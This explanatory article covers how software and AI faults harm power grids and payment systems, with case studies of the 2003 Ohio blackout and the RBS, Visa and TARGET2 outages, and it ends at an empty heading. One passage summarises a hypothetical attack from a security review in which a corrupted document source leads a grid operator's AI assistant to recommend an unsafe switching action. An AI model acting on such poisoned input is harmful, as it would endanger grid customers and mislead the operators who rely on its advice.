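# AI failure in automated power grids and payment systems

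## How machines run power grids and payment systems, and how a fault causes harm

A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, transformers and local wires that generates electricity and delivers it to customers. A payment system is the set of messages, accounts and rules used to move money between people or firms. Software runs most of both systems. It collects measurements from substations, adjusts the output of power stations, approves card purchases and moves balances between banks, mostly without anyone checking each action. Companies have since added machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from past data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine learning models now forecast electricity demand and score payments for fraud, and some firms have begun to use AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as giving answers.

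The term AI failure covers harm in which a learned model or an AI agent gave a wrong output, ran with a wrong configuration, fell under an attacker's influence, or was unavailable when people relied on it. Conventional software, worn equipment, and human decisions caused most documented disasters in grids and payments. These disasters are still relevant to AI because a circuit breaker opens on a wrong command, and a bank's ledger records a wrong entry, whatever kind of program sent it.

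### What a grid has to do every second

An alternating-current grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so power stations must produce at every instant what customers consume plus what the lines lose as heat. Frequency, the number of cycles the current completes each second, shows whether production matches that total. *Challenges and opportunities of inertia estimation and forecasting in low-inertia power systems* (2020) gives its nominal value as 50 hertz (Hz) in most of the world and 60 Hz in the Americas and some parts of Asia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees the reliability of that continent's high-voltage grid. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) likens each interconnection, a region whose generators all turn in step, to one large machine that speeds up when supply is too high, raising the frequency, and slows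 down when supply is too low.

Voltage has to stay within bounds as well. Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnection, but voltage differs from one substation to the next. It depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators and the fields around equipment without doing useful work. Low voltage can make motors stall and draw more current. High voltage strains insulation and causes generators to disconnect. In Spain and Portugal in April 2025, many interacting factors led to fast voltage increases and a cascade of generator disconnections, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

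Several layers of control hold these quantities steady. The table's times for inertia and the three control layers come from NERC, and the relay time reflects common engineering practice.

| Layer | When it acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Tens of milliseconds to a few seconds | A device disconnects a line, a machine or a block of customers when its measurements pass a set limit |
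| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Spinning generators give up energy of rotation and slow down |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds, starting within the first few | Governors at power stations raise output; motors slow and draw less |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | Automatic generation control and dispatchers bring frequency back to nominal |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Operators replace the reserves that the event used up |

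A governor works much like the cruise control of a car. It responds quickly because it measures frequency at its own power station and works without outside instructions. Governors only stop the fall in frequency, so the grid runs slightly slow until secondary control restores the nominal value.

Automatic generation control belongs to the minutes, although its arithmetic runs every few seconds. It is part of the control-room software: the systems that collect grid measurements, raise alarms and send commands to equipment. The collecting half, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), typically polls its measuring points every two to six seconds. The energy management system then recalculates, at least every six seconds, how far its area is out of balance. That figure is the area control error (ACE):

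ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S) − I_ME

NI_A and NI_S are the actual and scheduled net flow to neighbouring areas in megawatts, with inflow negative. F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequency. B is the area's duty to help hold frequency, given as a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, and I_ME corrects for meter error. In NERC's worked example, an area has bought 300 MW, 310 MW is flowing in, frequency is 60.01 Hz and B is −50. The result is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the area should be generating 5 MW more, and the software signals power stations to increase output. The calculation depends on incoming measurements. A 100 MW error in the reading from a line to a neighbour shifts the result by 100 MW, and if nobody catches it, the power stations move in the wrong direction.

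### How fast frequency falls

When a power station fails, customers go on consuming as before. For the first moments the missing power comes out of the rotation of the generators that remain, which is what engineers mean by inertia. As the machines slow, frequency changes at the rate

df/dt = ΔP · f₀ / (2 · H · S)

where:

- df/dt is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second;
- ΔP is generation minus demand just after the loss, in gigawatts, and so a negative number;
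- f₀ is the nominal frequency;
- H is the inertia constant in seconds, the time for which a generator could deliver its rated power from its rotation alone;
- S is the combined rating of the spinning generators, in gigavolt-amperes, which the reader can take here as gigawatts.

*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) puts H at between 2 and 7 seconds for typical power plants. H·S is the energy stored in the whole system. The factor of 2 appears because rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its energy loses only about 0.5% of its speed.

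A hypothetical 50 Hz system with 30 GW of generators and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds suddenly loses 2.2 GW of supply. Its frequency falls by 2.2 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.46 Hz, a second. If nothing responds, frequency reaches 49 Hz in about 2.2 seconds.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires automatic load shedding to begin at 49 Hz in Continental Europe and 48.8 Hz in Great Britain. Load shedding deliberately cuts off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. The first step cuts about 5% of national load, and further steps follow as frequency drops, until roughly 45% of customers' load is off at 48 Hz. In the invented system, the first step would remove 1.5 GW of demand and leave a shortfall of 0.7 GW. Frequency would then fall at about 0.15 Hz a second instead of 0.46, which would give the governors more time to respond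 but cause a local blackout.

The formula is a simplification and can understate or overstate how fast frequency falls. Denholm and colleagues count only the generators that survive the event, because a failed generator no longer contributes inertia. If the lost 2.2 GW had come from spinning machines, S would drop to 27.8, and frequency would fall faster, at 0.49 Hz a second, and reach 49 Hz after 2.0 seconds. However, many motors draw less power as they slow, which slows the fall. Denholm and colleagues give a typical American estimate of 1% to 2% less load for each 1% drop in frequency. In the invented system, that would reduce the shortfall by 0.6 to 1.2 GW by the time frequency reached 49 Hz. In the paper's own example, a 60 Hz system of thirty 1,000 MW generators loses one of them, and this reduction in load extends the time before load shedding from 1.8 to 2.2 seconds. The size of the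 loss has a much larger effect. Load shedding starts after about one second if the system loses 2,000 MW, and after more than six seconds if it loses 500 MW.

The formula is also inexact because, as Birchfield (2022) points out in *Inertia Adequacy in Transient Stability Models for Synthetic Electric Grids*, it treats the grid as a single generator with a single speed, whereas relays act on the frequency at their own location, which can differ noticeably from the average. Birchfield also reports that the Texas operator plans for a sudden loss of 2,750 MW and has concluded that the grid needs at least 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy. With those values, the formula gives a fall of 0.83 Hz a second, and load shedding at 59.3 Hz would begin in less than 0.9 seconds unless faster reserves responded first.

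An operator with two seconds to act would still be reading the alarm, so people cannot be the first to respond to a fault. Engineers choose relay limits and the amount of reserve beforehand, and dispatchers reroute power and reconnect customers afterwards. People have time to review a learned model's forecast for tomorrow, but not to veto a decision made in half a second, so any system that acts that quickly has to be safe before anyone switches it on.

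More of the fast response is moving into software. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronic converters called inverters. These lack the inertia of a heavy rotor, but Denholm and colleagues stress that they can detect and correct an imbalance many times faster than a steam valve. NERC is more guarded, saying that inverters emulate inertia "to varying degrees of success" and that very fast devices can interact and push against one another until the system becomes unstable. None of this requires AI, but it means that a coding or settings error can now affect a response that used to depend only on a spinning rotor.

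### How one loss becomes many

Grid operators plan ahead for failures by following the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major component. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the elements still in operation after such a loss must accommodate the new situation without violating operational security limits. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes the same principle for North America, citing the loss of a key generator or transmission facility as examples.

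In a cascading failure, each lost component overloads or disconnects the next. For example, three identical lines might carry 1,800 MW into a city, 600 MW each, when each can safely carry 1,000 MW. If one fails, its load shifts at once to the other two, which then carry 900 MW each, and the city keeps its power. If demand grows to 2,100 MW, each line carries 700 MW, still well within its limit, and the operator's screen shows no warning. But losing one line would now put 1,050 MW on each of the others. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it may touch a tree or reach its relay's limit. When the second line disconnects, all 2,100 MW shift to the third, and the city loses power.

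Since the danger is invisible in the measurements themselves, operators depend on computers to find it. The software first has to establish the present condition of the grid from readings that are incomplete and slightly wrong, a task known as state estimation. In its standard form the program looks for the state x (the voltage and phase angle at every substation) that makes this sum as small as possible:

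Σ [(z_i − h_i(x)) / σ_i]²

Here z_i is a measurement, h_i(x) is the value that the laws of circuits predict for it if the state is x, and σ_i is the meter's usual error, so accurate meters count for more. Because there are more measurements than unknowns, a single broken meter usually produces a noticeably large mismatch, and the program can discard its reading. False readings that agree with each other are much harder to find, as are errors in the network map, such as a line marked as connected when it is not.

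A second program then uses the estimated state to simulate each failure on a list of possible failures. Its warnings can be no more accurate than that estimate. If the software estimates that each of the three lines carries 600 MW when each really carries 700, the operator will conclude that the grid is secure.

The rule guards only against single losses, so a grid that can survive the loss of any one component may still collapse when three fail at once. The European regulation uses a separate term, exceptional contingency, for several simultaneous failures with a common cause. Engineers call it common-mode failure when many systems fail together because they share a component, setting, supplier or model. Failures can also cascade over very large areas. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003) estimates that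 the blackout, which predates machine learning in control rooms, affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load.

### The path of a card payment

Suppose a shopper taps a card to pay 40 pounds for groceries. The payment involves the shop, the shop's bank (the acquirer), the card network that links the banks, and the shopper's bank (the issuer). It passes through three stages, and only the last moves money between banks.

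Authorisation is the decision, made in seconds or less, to accept or refuse the payment. The terminal sends the amount and the card's details to the acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. The issuer's computers check that the card is genuine and the account holds enough money. They also run a fraud model, which compares the purchase with past ones and returns a score. If the score is above the issuer's threshold, the issuer refuses the payment or asks for further proof of identity. Some shops, acquirers and networks also score the payment before it reaches the issuer. Banks screen ordinary transfers in a similar way before they release the money. If the issuer approves the card payment, it sets aside 40 pounds of the shopper's balance and sends back a code. The shopper can then leave with the groceries, although the issuer has only promised the money and the shop has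 not yet received it.

Clearing usually happens later the same day. The acquirer submits the completed sale to the network, which works out what each bank owes the others after fees. Most of these debts cancel out. If bank A's customers spent 10 million pounds at shops that use bank B, and B's customers spent 9 million at shops that use A, then A owes B only 1 million. Settlement is the final transfer of that million, usually between accounts at the central bank. The acquirer credits the shop, often a day or more after the sale.

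The effect of a payment system fault depends on which stage fails. If authorisation stops, customers cannot spend their money. Card networks limit the disruption with stand-in approval, in which the network answers small requests on behalf of an issuer it cannot reach. This allows some fraud but keeps trade going. If a fault occurs after approval but before the reply reaches the shop, money can remain on hold in the shopper's account for a sale that never went through. If clearing stops, shops wait for payment for goods they have already handed over. If settlement stops, banks do not receive the money that others owe them.

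Unlike a power grid, a payment system can be paused while its operators investigate a fault. A bank that doubts its records can suspend transfers, compare ledgers and resume that evening. Its customers will be angry, but the bank can mostly recover its position. Pausing a grid would cut off its customers' power, which is itself the disaster. Pausing a payment system doesn't reverse transfers that have already settled, because settlement is designed to be final. If a bank sends money to another bank by mistake, it gets the money back only if the recipient returns it or a court orders its return.

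### Four routes to harm

Software causes harm in these systems in four ways: a wrong output, a misconfiguration, manipulation by an attacker, and the loss of a system on which others depend. A remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a more accurate fraud model does not help a bank whose data centre has lost power.

A wrong output is a false answer from a program that is running as its makers intended. In conventional software, an example is state estimation that uses a faulty map of the network. In learned models, the typical cause is distribution shift, when the cases a model meets come to differ from those it was trained on. A demand forecaster trained on mild winters may perform very well for years and then underestimate demand by several gigawatts in a severe frost, just when there is no spare capacity to cover the gap. In payments, a change in customers' habits can cause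 a wave of false declines, which are legitimate payments refused because the model judged them fraudulent. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes operations, because rare conditions can account for most of the harm to society. Their argument is conceptual and not based on measurements from a working control room, but it fits how grids fail, with demand surging, sensors degrading and equipment breaking at the same time and for the same reason.

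A misconfiguration is an error in the settings, permissions or connections around a program, which may itself be sound. For example, someone might set a relay's limit too tight, misplace the decimal point in a fraud threshold, or let an AI agent execute changes when it should only propose them. Such errors can go years without causing trouble. A relay with the wrong limit works normally until voltage comes near that limit, and if a company has copied the setting to a thousand devices, they all respond at once. AI adds more places where a setting can be wrong but otherwise changes this mechanism little.

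Manipulation requires an adversary, who may steal an operator's credentials and issue genuine commands, or falsify data that a program or person relies on. AI can be the attacker's tool or the target. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, accept that distinction but find it too coarse because it leaves out how a failure spreads. They describe a hypothetical grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant to triage incidents and advise on operations. An attacker corrupts one of the assistant's document sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure, and a tired operator with little time accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, and recovery takes longer. The scenario shows how manipulation can lead to a wrong output, and why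 human approval protects less than it seems to when the person has no independent source to check against.

When a system loses a dependency, it receives no answer rather than a false one. Dispatchers without alarms may not know that a line is down. A bank whose fraud model does not reply must refuse every payment, approve payments unscored, or fall back on cruder rules, and someone must have made that choice in advance. The extent of the harm depends on how many organisations rely on the same component. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared components in the AI supply chain, such as model weights, cloud providers and update channels, can expose otherwise independent organisations to a common failure. For example, two competing banks that buy fraud scores from the same supplier share a single point of failure.

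### How loss of power damages equipment and kills

Relays protect grid equipment by disconnecting it, even when this cuts off supply. A generator running far from its nominal speed can develop damaging vibration in its turbine blades, and excess voltage can destroy a transformer's insulation. Because disconnection prevents this damage, most blackouts leave the grid physically intact, and operators can restart it within hours or days. Birchfield nonetheless counts major equipment damage, along with blackout, among the worst outcomes of an unstable grid. Such damage occurs when protection fails, acts too late or has the wrong settings. Replacing a large transformer can take many months, so the damage turns an outage of hours into a much longer shortage. Outages also damage customers' equipment and goods, as molten metal and glass solidify in furnaces and refrigerated food and vaccines spoil.

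Blackouts kill people in several ways, most of them indirect. People who depend on a ventilator or an oxygen concentrator at home are safe only until the battery or spare cylinder runs out. In a heatwave, fans and air conditioning stop, and older people and those with heart disease are at the greatest risk. In winter, homes can get dangerously cold, even those with gas heating, because most modern boilers need electricity for their pumps and controls. Some families then run a petrol generator indoors or in a garage, or burn charcoal for warmth. Both give off carbon monoxide, a colourless, odourless gas that displaces oxygen in the blood and can kill a whole household in its sleep. Mobile phone masts have limited battery power and many home phones now run over broadband, so calls for an ambulance may fail when more people need one.

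Few of the death certificates mention a blackout. If a man dies of heart failure in an overheated flat, the records list only heart failure. Researchers therefore also estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the same place and season. This method includes deaths that no doctor linked to the outage, but it can't detect small increases. In a city where 150 people die on an ordinary day, chance alone moves that figure up or down by about 12 (the square root of 150, if deaths are independent). The method would clearly detect a one-day blackout that killed 60 people, but not one that killed 8. Heatwaves make the estimate even harder because they may cause both the blackout and many of the deaths that follow it.

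### How stopped payments do harm

Payment outages first hurt people who have no savings or other way to pay. A household with savings, cash and a second card at another bank barely notices a day's outage. A worker whose wages do not arrive on the day rent is due may incur penalty charges, and if the outage also blocks the household's only card, the family may be unable to buy food or fuel or collect a prescription. False declines can cause the same harm to a single customer while the rest of the system works normally, and this harm is easy to overlook because the bank's monitors show no fault.

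A fault in a payment system can leave banks short of liquidity, the money they have available to pay with right now. Suppose bank A expects 80 million pounds from bank B at noon and plans to use it to pay bank C at one o'clock. If B's systems are down, A must draw on its reserves, borrow, or make C wait, and C may have been counting on the same money. This can happen even when all three banks are solvent. The shortage can spread between banks much as overloads spread between power lines, but a central bank can give banks more time by lending against collateral and extending the working day, while grid operators may have only seconds to respond and no way to get more.

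It is harder to establish whether a payment outage alone has ever killed anyone than whether a blackout has. An outage could plausibly contribute to a death by stopping someone from buying medicine or food, or from topping up a prepaid electricity meter, but each of these problems can also have other causes. Bank outages also tend to affect only one bank's customers, so any additional deaths would be few and scattered across a country, and a count of excess deaths could not detect them. Banks and regulators measure these events in failed transactions, complaints and compensation. A death would come to light only if a coroner or a family traced it back to the failed payment, so the lack of a death toll in an outage report is weak evidence that nobody died.

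## Software faults before machine learning, 2003 to 2020

Conventional programs and network equipment failed in the North American blackout of August 2003 and in the three large European payment failures of 2012, 2018 and 2020. None of the four involved a learned model. Investigators have reconstructed them in enough detail to show which faults could recur with a learned model and which are specific to older kinds of software.

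### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarms stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, the electricity company that ran the high-voltage grid around Cleveland and Akron in northern Ohio. An operator first told the company's computer staff 88 minutes later. The fullest account of that afternoon is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

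The grid had already lost some of its margin at 13:31, when Eastlake 5, a generating unit near Cleveland, shut down. FirstEnergy did not run the program that simulates further losses to see what its grid could still survive. The Task Force's later simulations showed that the first loss of a main FirstEnergy line that afternoon left overloads that put the grid outside the N-1 rule, and that it would not have left them if Eastlake 5 had been running.

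Alarm software compares incoming readings with set limits and alerts operators when a line disconnects or a voltage falls too low. FirstEnergy's own analysis suggested that the alarm process stalled while handling one event, and that new readings then piled up and overflowed its memory buffers. According to press accounts from 2004, engineers at General Electric, which supplied the system, traced the stall to a race condition, a fault in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and the result depends on which gets there first. For example, if two processes each read a counter of waiting alarms at 7, add one and write back 8, the count is one short. At FirstEnergy, two processes wrote to a shared record at once and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Since the order of events can depend on milliseconds, a program with such a fault may pass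 its tests and run for years without trouble, and FirstEnergy had used this system since 1995.

Nothing on the operators' screens showed that the alarms had failed, so an empty alarm list looked the same as it would have if there were no problems to report. The rest of the control-room software still collected valid measurements and passed them to neighbouring companies, and FirstEnergy had no separate alarm to warn that the alarm system had stopped.

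At 14:41 the server running the alarm process failed, and the system moved its programs to a standby machine, as designed. The stalled alarm process moved with them, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds now took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on some paper chart recorders drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines. The servers automatically paged computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarm process was still frozen, and the staff did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

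### Three lines lost in 36 minutes

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy's area, was supposed to catch what FirstEnergy missed and had its own state estimation program. At 14:02 a line in a neighbouring company's area hit a tree and disconnected. Its loss had no significant effect on power flows around Cleveland, but the company did not promptly post the outage in the database that grid operators shared, so MISO's network map still had the line in service. Because the measurements did not match the map, the program could not reach a valid solution until staff corrected the map by hand. It reached one at 15:41, the same minute that FirstEnergy lost the third of its main lines.

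MISO received signals that circuit breakers had opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but operators had to look up which line a breaker belonged to, and the staff missed the alarms. Another MISO tool, which monitored heavily used routes, still treated the first failed line as available and so gave obsolete results.

The table lists the afternoon's events, starting with the first tree contact on FirstEnergy's grid. All the lines in it ran at 345 kilovolts (kV). American Electric Power (AEP) was the neighbouring utility to the south.

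| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | AEP telephones at 14:32; FirstEnergy has no alarm and does not pursue it |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and stays out, at 44% of its rating | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and stays out, at 88% of its rating | MISO calls at 15:36 to discuss what would happen if this line failed, unaware that it already has |
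| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line goes out for good, at 93% of its emergency rating | At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator tells computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:39–16:05 | Smaller 138 kV lines overload, sag and disconnect | At 15:46 the operator of the Perry nuclear plant calls for the third time to warn that the unit is close to shutting down |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line disconnects under overload | FirstEnergy has not declared an emergency or begun to cut off customers |

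The Task Force found that the first three lines were within their emergency ratings when they failed, and that trees had grown into space FirstEnergy should have kept clear. The company cut vegetation on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry. Overload and sag explain the later failures on the 138 kV lines, but popular accounts attribute the first three failures to them as well.

FirstEnergy's operators had many other signs of trouble, mostly from telephone calls. They discounted the calls because their screens showed no matching alarm. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the first fault, the operator replied that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. AEP staff then began to doubt their fault recorder and attributed its reading to a "fluke". FirstEnergy's operators also seldom told each other about the calls they took. They sat in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten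 logs, and had no wall map of the grid on which they might have noticed a missing line.

### How the overload spread

Sammis–Star was the last large line into northern Ohio from the south-east, and no tree touched it. A protection relay disconnected it after mistaking an overload for a short circuit. The common type of line relay divides voltage by current to obtain the apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

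A short circuit draws a large current and pulls voltage down, so the impedance Z (voltage divided by current) drops sharply. Relays of this type have a slower backup setting, zone 3, that detects faults well beyond the end of the line. By the Task Force's modelling, voltage at the Star substation had fallen to 90.8% of normal while the line carried 120% of its rated current. Z was therefore about 0.908 / 1.2, or 76% of its value at normal voltage and rated current, which was low enough to trip the relay. The Task Force judged that the relay worked as designed.

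Relays with the same setting disconnected many of the key lines that failed in the next five minutes. Power that had flowed north through Ohio shifted west and into Michigan. When that route failed at about 16:10:38, power surged from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario, counter-clockwise around Lake Erie, to reach customers in Michigan and Ohio. Relays disconnected lines along this path too. By 16:10:46 the north-eastern United States and eastern Ontario formed an electrical island with too little generation for its customers, and it broke into smaller islands, some of which collapsed. Most of New England kept its power because fast automatic load shedding helped bring generation there back into balance with demand. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

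The blackout might still have happened without the software bug. The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted it. Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy up to an hour to make that decision after the first main line failed. But the company had no automatic load shedding, could switch off few customers by remote control, and had never trained its operators on a simulator for such an emergency. FirstEnergy also used a normal rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for the Sammis–Star line, while its neighbours used 950. This difference may help explain why FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload that another coordinator reported at 15:56.

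The silent stop and the stale display could both recur with learned models, which grid operators have since begun to bring into control rooms. A demand forecaster whose weather feed has frozen may continue to return plausible numbers, and a dispatcher would have as little reason to distrust them as FirstEnergy's staff had to distrust an empty list. A second program can detect a stalled process by sending it a test event every few seconds and sounding an alarm if it doesn't answer. This check would have caught the fault in Ohio, but it would miss a model that answers on time and is wrong, which is the more typical failure of machine learning. The race condition could occur in the ordinary code around a model but has no counterpart in what the model has learned.

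The relay applied a rule for telling short circuits from heavy loads that worked under the conditions its designers had in mind but failed once the grid moved far outside them. A learned classifier would face the same difficulty, since cascades are rare and its training data would contain few of them. After 2003, though, engineers could calculate exactly which limit the relay had crossed and change that one setting. Correcting a learned model means retraining it, which may introduce new mistakes elsewhere.

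### Deaths, costs and mandatory standards

After the August 2003 blackout, some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force counted 50 million people in the affected area and cites estimates of the total cost in the United States of $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's gross domestic product fell by 0.7% that month, and Ontario's manufacturing shipments fell by 2.3 billion Canadian dollars. The American range is wide partly because economists have to infer the cost of a blackout from lost output and spoiled goods, and some of the lost output is made up later through overtime.

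Anderson and Bell, two public health researchers, estimated the deaths in New York City, where the outage lasted into a second day. They used generalised linear models, as *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* notes in comparing its own method with theirs. For daily deaths, a model of this kind usually has the form

log(expected deaths on day t) = a + (season, weekday and weather terms) + b · outage_t

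where outage_t is 1 on the days of the blackout and 0 on all others. Ordinary days fix the first terms, and e^b is then the factor by which the outage multiplied deaths. Anderson and Bell found an increase of 28%, or about 90 excess deaths, according to the review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Those two numbers imply that roughly 320 people would have died over the same period without a blackout. Chance alone would move a count of that size by about 18, so an excess of 90 is very unlikely to be noise.

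According to the study's figures, quoted in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%. Accidents are a small share of all deaths, so they can account for only about a dozen of the 90 extra deaths. The rest were from illness. People aged 65 to 74 had the largest increase. Suggested reasons include climbing stairs when lifts stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* adds that buildings of more than six floors lost the pumps that supplied drinking water. Heat is a more doubtful cause. The review lists it as possible, but *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of Tokyo, points out that the New York outage came on an evening of moderate temperatures.

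Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed above normal for the rest of the month. This counts against one objection to such estimates, that a blackout may only bring forward by a few days the deaths of people who were already close to dying. If that were so, deaths should have dropped below normal afterwards.

In 2003, the reliability rules of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) carried no legal penalties and included no standard for clearing vegetation. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for breaking them, according to the press release reproduced in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*. The federal energy regulator, FERC, set out a reliability policy within days of the final report in April 2004, but it needed a new law to enforce standards across the industry. Congress passed that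 law as part of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory standards, including one on trees, took effect in June 2007.

### An untested rollback at RBS

Banks process much of their work in batches. Card purchases, wages and standing orders accumulate during the day, and overnight a program called a batch scheduler starts thousands of jobs in a fixed order, because each job depends on the results of earlier ones. Customers see their new balances in the morning.

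On 17 June 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland group (RBS) upgraded the software that handled its overnight account updates. According to Finextra, a financial technology news site, staff noticed problems and removed the upgrade without first testing the effect of removing it. They did not realise that the upgraded software was incompatible with the previous version, and the overnight processing failed. RBS ran accounts for NatWest and Ulster Bank as well as its own. The Bank of England's *Prudential Regulation Authority fines Royal Bank of Scotland* (2014) reports that the failure directly affected at least 6.5 million customers in the United Kingdom. Computer Weekly's *Regulators fine Royal Bank of Scotland ₤56m for IT failure* reports that it froze 12 million accounts and that customers could not reach their money for a week or more. Financial Planning Today describes a disruption of several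 weeks.

The effects of one night's mistake lasted so long partly because missed batch jobs had to be fitted around each following night's regular work. Suppose a hypothetical bank's nightly jobs take eight hours and the available window is ten. If all the jobs fail one night, the bank has eight hours of extra work and only two spare hours a night, so it needs four more nights to catch up. A bank that normally finishes in time may therefore still have little capacity to recover.

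The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the banks £42 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined them £14 million. The £56 million total would have been £80 million without a 30% discount for settling early, and it excludes compensation to customers. The FCA named a software compatibility problem as the immediate cause and the banks' poor control of technology risk as the underlying one. It did not blame underinvestment, but the bank had already increased its spending, announcing in 2013 an extra £750 million over three years to make its systems more secure and resilient (RBS, 2014). Since March 2014 it has run four separate schedulers for its brands, so that a fault in one is much less likely to stop the others, and it reports that processing is now twice as fast. In the invented example, doubling the speed would let the bank clear the backlog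 from a lost night by the end of the next one.

An untested change is as easy to make to a learned model as to a scheduler, and CrowdStrike's faulty security update of 2024 showed that companies were still making such changes after RBS's 2012 outage. Restoring an earlier version is risky for both. A bank that retrains its fraud model may also change the data it feeds in, for example by recording the time of a purchase in a new format. If the new model performs badly and the bank restores the old one, the old model receives inputs it was never trained on, and it may score every payment slightly wrongly without crashing. RBS's fault left a visible queue of unfinished jobs, and the bank could still work out each correct balance from its records. A faulty fraud model completes every decision, so it leaves no queue, and staff have no exact answer to compare with its scores.

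### Half-broken equipment at Visa Europe

Visa's European network failed on 1 June 2018 because a network switch partly broke. Visa processed European payments in two data centres, each able to carry the whole load alone. Each centre had two core switches, which direct messages between computers, and the second was supposed to take over if the first failed. Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals rare datacentre switch fault* quotes the company's letter to a parliamentary committee, which described a "very rare partial failure" of a component in a switch at the primary centre. The switch could no longer do its job, but the backup did not take over because the switch had not failed completely.

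The fault then spread to the healthy secondary centre. Banking Day's *Visa explains its European glitch* reports that the primary centre kept trying to synchronise messages with the secondary centre, creating a backlog that slowed its processing of new payments. According to Tech Monitor, Visa admitted that it had no software to detect such a failure automatically.

Finextra's *Visa says 5.2m payments failed during 10 hour outage* reports that the outage lasted from 14:35 until 00:45 the next morning. Cardholders attempted 51.2 million payments across Europe in that time, and 5.2 million failed, about one in ten. FinanceFeeds' *Visa hires external party to conduct review of latest system failure* adds that the fault affected 1.7 million of the 16 million British cards in use during those hours. The number of failed payments may overstate or understate the harm to customers and shops, because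 it counts each failed retry separately and omits shoppers who saw the queue and left. Visa promised compensation and commissioned an independent review. The Bank of England (2019) took supervisory action the following March, by which time Visa had accepted all of the review's recommendations.

Partial failure is the part of this case most relevant to learned models. Backup systems are usually designed for components that either work or stop working. A fraud model that has begun to misclassify one kind of purchase still responds within its time limit, so the backup does not take over. Operators can detect the problem only by checking the model's outputs, for instance by tracking the share of payments it declines for each type of shop. The chain of messages that overloaded Visa's second site, by contrast, resulted from network design and would have been the same whatever software scored the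 payments.

### TARGET2 and the third-party device

Whereas Visa's fault stopped authorisations, a fault on 23 October 2020 stopped settlement for much of the euro area. It disrupted TARGET2, the system through which euro-area central banks settled large payments one at a time, immediately and with finality. Finextra (2020) reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) traced the outage to a software defect in an outside supplier's network device and ruled out a cyberattack. According to a later secondary analysis by BTW Media, a configuration change made to prepare for weekend network maintenance activated the defect.

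The outage lasted so long because recovery failed repeatedly. According to BTW Media, service stopped at about 14:40, a switch to backup equipment in the same region did not work, and the emergency module for urgent payments was also unavailable. The operators then moved the service to another region, and full message processing returned at about 01:20, more than ten and a half hours after service stopped. The ECB put the outage at almost ten hours in a November announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *ECB Announces Independent Review Of Payments System Outage* (2020), while later reports put it at almost eleven. The figures may differ because some count to the first partial recovery and others to the last.

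Banks could not settle payments, move liquidity or complete securities trades during that time. Their use of the ECB's deposit facility, where they place spare money overnight, fell by €416 billion. The drop reflects money that banks could not move rather than money they lost, since most of it was still in their accounts.

The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the outage and four other major technical incidents that affected settlement services that year. It made 18 recommendations, which the ECB (2021) committed to carrying out. According to Finextra (2021), the review identified crisis management as a key failure. The central banks expanded the teams that independently check how the operators handle risk, and they improved communication with the market.

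A learned model that a bank buys from a supplier could have the same kind of defect, one that stays dormant until someone changes a setting. The bank cannot read the supplier's code or usefully interpret the model's weights, and testing covers only the settings that somebody thinks to try. The failed backup would have been the same problem with or without AI. A recovery plan needs rehearsal under conditions close to a real emergency, and TARGET2's plan failed at several steps.

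### How one bank's stoppage drains others

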